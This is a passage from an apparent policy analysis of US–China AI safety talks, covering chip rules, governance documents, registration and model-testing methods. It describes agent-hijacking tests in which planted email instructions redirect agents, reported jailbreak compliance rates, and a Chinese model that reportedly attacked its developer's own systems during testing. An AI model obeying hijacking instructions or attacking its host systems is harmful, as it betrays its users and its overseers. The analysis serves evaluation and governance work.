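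Both countries have thus moved the talks from diplomats to economic officials. Bessent and He are responsible for matters their presidents care about, so the change probably gives the talks more authority than they had in Geneva, though it does not add expertise.

The gap could stop a conversation early. A Chinese regulator might ask how American testers judge whether a model would help a beginner grow a pathogen. A Treasury official would not know the answer. A tester from CAISI would, but the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the company that built the model might have to approve sharing it. Without advance permission, the tester could not answer until the next round.

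MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts. That would work only if the two governments decided beforehand what the experts could say. Sending the same experts each time would also help, because a tester who has heard in one round how the other side's method failed can ask about the fix in the next.

### The only track Washington accepts

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A day later, Trump told reporters about safeguards he and Xi had agreed on. Trump's two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that many countries write together. But his interest in guardrails of any kind is limited. In September he had said he was reluctant to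 add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

China says it wants both routes. On 28 September Guo endorsed a central role for the UN in governing AI and, in the same answer, said China was ready to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue, Xinhua reported. Yuyuan Tantian likewise wants more countries to have a voice. On 16 November Mao criticised "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI when a reporter asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, according to China News Service (2026). Countries outside the two-member US–China dialogue might see it as such a circle, though China evidently does not.

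The United States and China may not have a real choice for now between holding separate talks and working through existing international declarations. If their officials are to compare testing methods while Trump is president, they will almost certainly have to do it in their own channel, whatever the merits of the UN. This is a strong practical argument for separate talks, but it depends on one administration's policy and would lapse with it. Washington's objection to global rules also does not prevent it from sharing the results of the bilateral talks later, since it endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Declaration and an exchange of methods in a shared forum would not be regulation.

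### Supporters and critics of the talks

The former American officials Chow interviewed support the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The same talks would let Chinese experts judge American AI, and the side with more experience testing frontier models has more to reveal.

Critics fear intelligence gathering, and Senator Blumenthal's warning about theft of intellectual property is one version of that fear. The incident channel could also help a rival. If a model escaped through a flaw in widely used software, a prompt and detailed warning would reveal the flaw before anyone had repaired it. Officials could reduce this risk by describing only the effects at first and explaining the cause after the repair.

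MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to a few technical risks: cyber threats, misuse of AI to make weapons, and failures of reliability. They would exclude export controls and access to American models. But the two governments accuse each other over one of the remaining subjects, cyber threats. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

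Other critics fear delay. Trump's charge of a "sick conspiracy" rested on the idea that warnings about AI would slow American companies and let China catch up. This objection is weak against the announced plan, which doesn't require any company to postpone a model. It would be stronger if the talks moved on to Abiri's subject, because a new duty to test a model before release can delay it.

The talks so far give the most support to the worry about bargaining. The governments held their first AI session as part of trade consultations, and Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, metals that many electronics need and whose export China restricts. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits. Officials who discuss both AI safety and trade will be tempted to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

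### The November chip rule

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again. Earlier controls mainly covered chips China wanted to buy. The new rule also covers chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reports.

The rule is some evidence against the critics who expected Washington to trade chips for safety. Bessent told CNBC that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them. If China has little interest in the H200, Washington could not get much in return for it anyway, and rented computing power would probably be a more valuable concession.

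Xi did not cancel the meeting over the rule, and he still called for coordination on AI risks. The two leaders can evidently discuss AI safety while one government restricts the other's chips, but their experts may find it harder. Chinese delegates in Geneva turned quickly to export controls, and their successors now have a new grievance. If CAISI's testers join the American delegation, they will come from the Commerce Department, which wrote the rule. Bessent leads the AI talks, but he does not control the testers he needs or the chip policy his counterparts most want to discuss. He has also acknowledged differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, although he played them down after Shenzhen.

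There is no evidence that the rule prevented a November round. The presidents can next address either subject at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

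## How far US and Chinese governance documents agree

American and Chinese officials have agreed to exchange views on AI but have not published a list of topics. Comparing what each country has written about AI at home is one way to find suitable topics. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents and found that the two countries agree more widely on the risks of AI than on how to govern it.

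### What the study compared

The researchers read the 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. These included government policies and companies' own governance documents. The researchers marked 430 passages and sorted them by topic, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance texts. They then used their own judgement to grade the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

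There were fewer American documents than Chinese ones, but they supplied 189 of the passages, an average of between 13 and 14 each, compared with about eight per Chinese document. A grade describes only how similar the texts are. Two governments can write nearly the same sentence about reliable AI even if one enforces it and the other leaves compliance to companies.

### Wider agreement on risks than on methods

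Both countries' documents express concern about AI systems that are opaque to their users or fail unpredictably. Siddiqui and colleagues graded the overlap on such risks as strong or moderate. They graded it as moderate for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains the difference behind that grade. American laboratories defined these capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically.

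US and Chinese documents also agreed on some aspects of governance. Both countries' documents favour consulting a wide range of people about AI and using AI itself to improve safety. But regulators can learn little from each other's support for consultation. The documents overlapped only weakly on liability, which determines who pays when an AI system causes harm.

Governments probably agree more easily about risks than about governance methods because naming a risk commits them to little. A governance method gives some agency power over companies, and it has to fit the country's existing law. China's internet regulator can require a company to file its model, while an American agency usually needs Congress to give it that power.

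The US and Chinese documents agree more on risks than on methods. Both governments had already accepted much of the agreement on risks in the Bletchley Declaration, which weakens it as a reason for separate talks. Separate talks would add more if they dealt with methods.

Weak agreement on a topic does not necessarily make it unsuitable for bilateral talks. In a July 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan argues that getting each country better at building AI safely matters far more than having both adopt the same safety measures. Under this approach, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each side would share selected information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, and each would decide how to use what it received. On this view, the two governments need to share a problem but do not need the same rule for dealing with it, and a regulator may learn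 most from a counterpart who has tried something different.

The topics with the most overlap may not be the ones that matter most to participants in talks. A participant in several expert discussions wrote in Geopolitechs after the 2024 Geneva talks that the Americans were less concerned with misinformation, copyright or privacy than with whether China took existential risks seriously.

### Registration: computation or audience

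Registration methods can differ widely even when they all require developers to report to the government. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted in training) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so its developer would have had to report it. The same model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would not have applied.

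China's filing procedure instead applies to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to a notice from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). These services must also undergo a security assessment (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026). Three hypothetical systems show how the two rules differ.

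| Invented system | US reporting under the 2023 order | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, used only inside a bank | Yes | No |
| Public chatbot trained with 10^24 operations | No | Yes |
| Public chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |

The American rule was meant to cover powerful models before anyone released them, including ones the public would never use. It could miss a smaller model that efficient training had made just as capable. The Chinese rule covers small services with large audiences but can miss a dangerous model that a laboratory does not release.

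China has much more experience running a register. By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local regulators had registered another 955 applications that use a model already in the register. Regulators added 133 of these filings and 224 of the registrations in September and October. Companies must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the application or on its product page, so users can see which model it uses.

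American officials could learn from China's filing system how to handle many applications, when to require a new filing after a model changes, and how to treat a company that builds on someone else's model. They could apply those lessons to a register of models that pose biological or cyber risks, without adopting China's political criteria. But the totals do not show whether filing made any service safer, and Chinese officials would have to publish more before Americans could judge that.

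### Bias: one word, different tests

US and Chinese documents use similar language about bias, but each country's testers look for it in a different society. Siddiqui and colleagues use this example to show that similar wording can lead to different tests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and age, which are familiar categories in American law. They also prohibit discrimination by region and occupation, which are less prominent there.

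Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants. An American tester might submit the same CV twice, changing only the name from one common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans. A Chinese tester might change the applicant's home province. The model could pass one test and fail the other, and both testers would accurately report whether it was biased.

The US and China could share the method of changing one detail in a CV and comparing the results, but each would have to supply the social categories for its own country. They could also discuss how many CVs a reliable test needs and how large a difference should count as a failure. A joint statement against bias would not help with this, because both countries' documents already oppose bias.

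### Does "safety" mean the same thing?

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that this problem goes much deeper than bias, and that American, Chinese and European officials use the same words but govern different things. The paper compares policy texts from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words appear near each other.

Their method moves a window of 15 words through each text and counts how often two words fall inside it together. A score then compares that count with chance:

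score(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(a, b) is the share that contains both. The score is 0 if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

In the American texts, the words closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the words closest to *anquan*, the usual translation of "safety", were "stability" (0.242) and "testing" (0.226), with "filing" a little further away (0.196). Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat safety as an engineering problem, while Chinese officials treat it as part of keeping society stable. They call this difference "structural incommensurability", meaning that the two systems have no common object to measure, and they doubt that technical adjustments can align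 them.

The American half of this evidence is very thin. Because the windows overlap, a single appearance of a word falls into 15 of them. "Robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows in the American texts, and 14 of those also contain "safety", as would happen if the two words appeared side by side once. The figure for "reliability" also seems to come from one appearance. The Chinese result is firmer, since "stability" appears about nine times and almost always near *anquan*. But *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so some of the difference comes from comparing it with only one of the two English words.

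The study is more persuasive on methods. The most influential terms in the Chinese network concern generated content and labelling, while those in the American network are areas of use such as education, employment and finance. This agrees with the finding that the countries differ more over methods than over risks.

Guo and Zhang recommend ways of translating between systems instead of universal standards. The Brookings and Tsinghua glossary is one example of such translation. The two governments could extend this work, so even this pessimistic study gives some support to separate talks. But its claim that the systems cannot be aligned is too strong for the evidence. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software measures the same ability in both countries, even if their officials define safety differently.

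### A venue for each topic

The 2025 study recommends different forums for different topics: official talks for security testing, standards bodies for product safety, and Track II meetings for computing thresholds and registration. The longer January 2025 report by Siddiqui and colleagues gives similar advice and adds a role for industry groups.

The longer report recommends that governments use official talks to discuss how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state actors. The latter was also Bessent's stated aim for the 2026 talks. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, considers preventing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Officials have to lead these discussions because much of the information is secret.

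Companies that sell AI products abroad benefit if one test of reliability is valid in many countries. Siddiqui and colleagues would accept either an existing standards body or a new forum for this work. In November 2026, China's market regulator said that China and several other countries were drafting an international standard on handling the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models, according to Xinhua. Xinhua's report does not name the other countries, so it is not evidence of American involvement.

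Companies could admit Chinese firms to existing industry groups or set up separate discussions with them. Werner (2025), in *Report Highlights Opportunities for U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Governance*, names the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity as one group that could include them. Content provenance means keeping a record of where an image or video came from and whether AI made it.

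Unofficial experts in Track II dialogues can explore registration and computing thresholds while their governments are undecided about them. This approach has become more useful since Washington dropped its reporting rule, because American officials no longer have a federal scheme to compare with China's. But the experts' conclusions may not reach policymakers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the researchers in these dialogues as largely separate from the specialists who brief Congress.

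RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers how much each topic might help a rival, which leads to a different order. It puts risk management frameworks, red lines and experience of running a safety institute among the safer subjects, because they are less likely to help China develop or deploy AI. By that standard, official talks might do better to discuss registration before tests for dangerous capabilities. According to Werner, the longer report also acknowledges that sharing evaluation methods could expose sensitive technology.

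The two approaches can be combined. Officials could start with how their agencies organise testing, such as who decides whether a result is serious enough to delay a release, and discuss the tests themselves once they know what they can safely disclose. Overlap between the two countries' documents does not show what officials can safely disclose or whether the two governments are willing to talk.

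### A separate dialogue and the existing declarations

In the longer report, Siddiqui and colleagues start from the shared texts. They treat the declarations and the 2024 talks as earlier steps and ask which topics would give later dialogues the best chance of progress. They advise the US and Chinese governments to strengthen the official dialogue that already existed, so they support separate bilateral talks, though not as the only venue.

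They did not measure how much such a dialogue would repeat the international declarations, because they compared only what each country wrote for itself.

The Bletchley Declaration and the American-led UN resolution together already cover several topics in the US and Chinese documents: the dangers of frontier models, testing before release and labelling. Neither covers registration or computing thresholds. This rough comparison suggests that a separate dialogue would add more on those last two subjects, though progress would probably be slow because the US and Chinese documents differ so much on them.

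### Weaknesses in the evidence

The study largely measured agreement between China and the Biden White House. Of the 189 American passages, 161 (85 percent) come from executive-branch texts, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order. A president can revoke such an order in a day, as Trump did. Laws passed by Congress or the states might have given a different result.

Another weakness is that the researchers reported no formal measure of reliability. In studies of this kind, two people often grade the same material separately and then calculate how far their agreement exceeds chance. If they agreed on 70 percent of grades and chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, their score would be (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. Without such a figure, readers cannot tell how many of the topics graded "moderate" another person would have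 graded strong or weak. The general finding about risks and methods is more reliable than any single grade because it rests on many grades.

### What has changed since 2024

The documents date from 2024 or earlier, and both countries have since changed their policies. They have probably moved closer together on some topics and further apart on others.

| Topic | In the documents studied | Since then | Probable effect |
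|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate overlap | Leading Chinese companies have begun to assess them and limit some releases | Closer |
| Registration and thresholds | US rule based on computation, Chinese rule based on audience | Washington dropped its rule and China kept adding filings | Further apart |
| Bias | Similar wording, different tests | Washington now stresses ideological bias | Further apart |
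| Liability | Weak overlap | China's highest court explained when providers are at fault | Perhaps closer |

The clearest change is in dangerous capabilities. In early December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy for assessing systemic risks, with stricter safety requirements before it releases its most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). Another Chinese company, MiniMax, restricted some abilities of its M4 model after the model, in testing, broke published encryption schemes and combined software flaws to attack the company's own systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also cites evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests have moved closer to American and British ones. The 2025 study counted company documents, so these changes would probably raise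 its moderate grade. However, companies can easily abandon such policies, and the account of MiniMax's tests comes from the company itself.

The United States now has less to compare on registration. It still had no binding federal law on AI in early 2026, according to *Bounding the Black Box*. The main American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Camp and Bachman say it gives limited help with the risks it identifies. California has kept the 10^26 figure in a state law, SB 53, but federal officials cannot offer the state's experience as their own. The law took effect in January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.

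China has extended its rules and is enforcing them more actively. Mills reports that a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, covers AI agents and open-source models. Mills also reports that regulators penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the labelling rules. Chinese officials could now tell their American counterparts what the labelling rules require and how companies try to avoid labels.

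The wording used to discuss bias has changed more than the problem itself. Trump's January 2025 order calls for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An American official who asks about bias today may want to know whether a model favours a political view, while China requires models to favour one. The CV test would still suit both countries, but officials might have to discuss it without using the word "bias".

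Agreement on liability is harder to judge. China's Supreme People's Court has said that providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they are at fault, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. American negligence law also depends on fault, so lawyers from the two countries can now discuss a more specific question, which is how much care is enough for a system that acts on its own.

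### Values and the role of the United Nations

Camp and Bachman reach a less hopeful conclusion than the 2025 study because they compare what the two governments want AI rules to protect. They found Chinese policy documents highly consistent from 2019 to 2024. China supports the UN and developing countries, and insists that international rules respect each country's values and policies. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 extends that respect to economic and social systems and to religious and cultural traditions.

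The Biden administration worked more through groups of countries committed to democracy. It promoted AI principles in the G7, where China has no seat. In September 2024 it signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that China did not help negotiate. Camp and Bachman note that China has used AI to monitor its own population, including Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They think the difference in values has probably hindered earlier attempts to agree on standards.

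This account is compatible with the overlap Siddiqui and colleagues found. Both governments can want a hospital's AI to be reliable while disagreeing about whether the police should use AI to track a religious minority. The optimistic reading holds for subjects like hospital reliability but not for subjects like police surveillance. Sorting passages by topic can also hide this difference, because a sentence about "security" may concern either kind of subject.

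Camp and Bachman suggested in April 2025 that values might matter less under Trump, whose new executive order emphasises "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" and has no specific language on democracy or human rights. The resumption of official talks in 2026 is consistent with this, although alarm about powerful new models was probably a bigger cause. Saying less about democracy gives American and Chinese officials one fewer reason to argue before they reach technical subjects.

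The disagreement over the UN, however, has grown. Camp and Bachman expected the Trump administration to be less willing to use the UN for AI policy, and its vote against the scientific panel's members confirmed this. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown hosted by Barbados and the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Xinhua reported. China has long asked for a similar arrangement, and Washington says it will not accept one.

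Under Trump, differing values hinder separate talks less than before, but the dispute over the UN makes it harder to work through a shared forum. Both depend on American politics. A later president could again base AI policy on democracy and human rights, and officials who had kept to subjects such as reliability and dangerous capabilities would then have the least to renegotiate.

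## Exchanging methods for testing AI models

Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, but neither government has described what its testers would hand over. The testers could just name a danger, or they could go as far as showing each other the exact questions they put to a model. Sharing more detail would let them learn more, but it would also increase the risk of helping a rival or an attacker.

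### The steps of a test

An AI agent that manages someone's email may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. Testers can check for this weakness, known as agent hijacking, in five steps.

1. They choose a harm. Here, the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user.
2. They write tasks. They might build a simulated office, give the agent ordinary work and plant malicious instructions in some of the messages.
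3. They set a pass mark, for instance that the agent may follow no more than one planted instruction in a hundred.
4. They run the model, often several times on each task, because it can respond differently to the same words.
5. Someone decides what follows from the result, such as release, repair or delay.

CAISI ran tests of this kind on DeepSeek's models in 2025. NIST, its parent body, describes the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow the malicious instructions. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

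Each government has the most experience with steps the other has neglected. Chinese regulators choose which harms to test for and set the pass marks, but leave companies to write the questions. CAISI writes many of its own tasks, but it publishes no pass mark and can't stop a company from releasing a model.

### Chinese tests: mostly content

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, set out detailed testing instructions in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. It wrote the document with research institutes and companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. A company that has to file a chatbot with the regulator tests it against a list of 31 risks, or hires another firm to do so, and submits a report.

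| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Companies draw each sample at random. For the first test, they check answers by hand, by keyword and with software that sorts text into categories, and the model has to reach 90 percent by every method. A model that refused everything would pass one of the other two tests and fail the other. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a general-purpose chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss China.

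Companies also check at least 4,000 items of their training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be free of the listed risks. American officials could usefully ask how well these checks work, because CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models cover only the finished model.

Eight of the 31 risks are listed as content that violates "socialist core values". Three of these directly concern the political order: incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the state's security or image, and separatism. Most of the other five, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would worry American companies too. The remaining 23 cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals, and poor answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

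TC260 asks for at least 50 questions on each of the first eight risks, so the three political ones could account for as few as 150 of the 2,000. But regulators care about these three more than that count suggests. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the standards to leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. Similarly, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes hearing in Shanghai that July, from contacts close to the regulators, that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, with little attention to weapons.

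Under the 2024 document, companies must pay attention to the security risk that AI could write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy itself. But none of these dangers is among the 31 risks covered by the tests, so companies don't have to write test questions about them.

The pass mark would also work badly for such dangers. Suppose TC260 added biological weapons to the list and a company wrote 50 questions on them in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous help on all 25 and answered everything else properly would score 97.5 percent, well above the pass mark. An average works for frequent, minor harms such as insulting answers, but even one answer that helps someone build a weapon may be too many, so testers need a separate threshold for weapons questions.

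The successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same 31 risks, question banks and pass marks, and adds step-by-step instructions for checking whether a company meets each requirement. Companies must now write questions in every language and medium their service supports, and inspect their models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The requirements no longer include the warning about biological and chemical weapons, although China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists that danger, according to the Asia Society. CSET considers it unclear how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

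Researchers outside the regulator have more to offer on dangerous abilities. Triolo and Graylin consider the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China. It builds large models, and its OpenCompass system covers hundreds of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before release, and the laboratory competes with the companies whose models it would judge. Researchers in Beijing led by Zeng Yi have also developed a set of tests for extreme risks.

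### American tests: mostly ability

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can only make recommendations.

Its 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safety training. In that test, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

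CAISI also tested models' political answers and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did. NIST later published a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both governments test what models say about Chinese politics, but a chatbot that repeats the party's account of a disputed event could satisfy a Chinese tester and lose marks with an American one. Officials have no best practice to exchange on this subject because they disagree about what a good answer is.

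Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This makes it harder for Chinese officials to treat CAISI as a neutral technical partner. The Asia Society also thinks CAISI would be indispensable to serious talks on testing but politically awkward as a formal counterpart.

Testers can learn more from CAISI's next major DeepSeek evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). It covers cyber tasks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with no political score. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests, which included unpublished tasks, it performed like one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks on which V4 did best, or V4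 may have been trained on some of the published questions.

CAISI guarded against the first problem by committing to its benchmarks in advance, and against the second by using tasks that developers had not seen. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. A Chinese laboratory could copy all three precautions without seeing any secret questions.

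It could copy the scoring method too, which CAISI adapted from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task where DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

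### The classified benchmark

In June 2026 Trump ordered a much more secretive kind of test. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

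The Asia Society explains that the benchmark is secret because a published threshold could reveal what the United States can do in cyber attack and defence. It adds that officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing evaluations while agencies implemented the order. The American government was therefore preparing to publish less about testing just as it began planning talks with China.

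The order also gives Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the talks, a part in designing the testing process. He could not show his Chinese counterparts the details of the test without declassifying them. The test covers only cyber abilities, which are particularly hard for the two governments to discuss while Washington accuses Beijing of hacking American infrastructure. The Asia Society thinks misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction may be an easier topic to start with, since neither government wants other groups to acquire such weapons.

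### Biological weapons at three levels of exchange

Officials could choose among three levels of detail when exchanging methods for testing whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon.

Governments could begin by naming biological weapons as a risk and agreeing that each country's testers should check for it. This would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. It would add little to the Bletchley Declaration, which already expresses concern about biotechnology, unless it changed what testers do. It could do so in China, where companies can complete all the required tests without asking any questions about biological weapons.

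At the second level, governments would share who takes part in a test, how it is scored and the threshold for action. Testers often run an uplift study, which compares people who use a model with people who don't. Suppose 100 beginners try a harmless planning exercise that stands in for the dangerous work, and another 100 try it with the model's help. Ten succeed without the model and 25 with it, a gain of 15 percentage points.

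If the government requires extra safeguards for gains above 10 points, this model seems to need them. But with groups this small, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true gain could be from about 5 to 25 points. Testers have to decide in advance whether to act on the middle estimate or the worst case. Testers in other countries could learn a lot from how they made that choice and whether it led to false alarms.

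This level carries a moderate risk. Someone trying to build a dangerous model would gain a way to measure progress, and a company could aim to score just below the threshold. Testers can reduce this risk by describing how they set a threshold without giving the number.

The two governments would learn the most from sharing their tasks and results. Each could run the other's test, check its claims and find gaps in its own work, such as a request that a model refuses in English but answers in Chinese. But a good set of tasks is close to a list of the steps that specialists find hardest, and the correct answers are even more dangerous. An attacker could use the results to see which models help most. Developers who saw the tasks could also train their models on them, and the test would then measure little. For biological weapons, the two governments should not share tasks or results.

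American nuclear specialists have already separated the second level from the third. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting, according to the Asia Society. They and the company also developed software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and are sharing the method behind it with other developers through an industry group.

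Two governments could compare secret tests without revealing them. Each would run its own test on the same open-weight model and tell the other only the verdict and the general method. If Chinese testers passed a model that American testers failed, both governments would know that one of them had probably missed something. CAISI already runs DeepSeek's downloadable models on rented chips, and its 2025 comparison included an open-weight American model, gpt-oss, that Chinese testers could run in the same way. Exchanging verdicts would still reveal a little about how strict each government is.

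### How much sharing helps a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger more systematically. The 22 researchers, who include Singer and Bengio, considered whether joint work might advance the most powerful AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They applied these four criteria to four areas and sorted the areas into two groups, without ranking them within each group.

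| Area | Example | A main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used in training | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government bends the standard to its own advantage | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | A partner misuses or sabotages them | More difficult |
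| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to attack computer systems | The test reveals secrets or ways to improve a model | More difficult |

Sharing a new way to draw out a model's full ability can help a rival improve its models as well as its tests. Testers look for such methods because they want to know the most a model can do. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the phrase into their products.

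The researchers considered only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits to later work. This omission matters most for protocols, which they judged safe largely because protocols put into writing what every party already knows. For the same reason, a regulator learns little from them. Comparing how each agency handled a failed test would be more useful but somewhat riskier.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals cooperate on evaluations that involve few secrets, such as testing whether a model produces false or biased content. But American and Chinese testers would not agree on which political statements were false. They would agree on biological weapons, though much of the detail on that subject has to stay secret.

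Bucknall and colleagues recommend the reliability of tests as a subject for joint research. Testers could compare how they detect questions that were in a model's training data, how many times they run each task and how they calculate a margin of error. They could do this without agreeing about politics or disclosing a dangerous task.

The danger of helping a rival also depends on what the rival already has. Chinese laboratories already have hundreds of benchmarks through OpenCompass, so American advice on ordinary testing would help them only modestly. Advice on drawing out a model's hidden skills could help them much more, particularly if CAISI is right that Chinese models are about eight months behind. American officials should guard these techniques more closely than their sampling methods.

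Withholding help is also risky for the United States, because a dangerous Chinese model that anyone can download threatens Americans too. Fixing DeepSeek's weakness to jailbreaks would give limited protection, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Helping Chinese testers recognise a dangerous ability before release would be more useful, because the company could still withhold the model.

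According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports a mutual exchange of evaluation and red-teaming methods, but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". CAISI's officials would probably get a poor reception if they arrived with a finished test for Chinese companies to take. They would do better to ask in return, for example, what Chinese regulators have learned from testing more than a thousand public services.

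### Joint testing among allies

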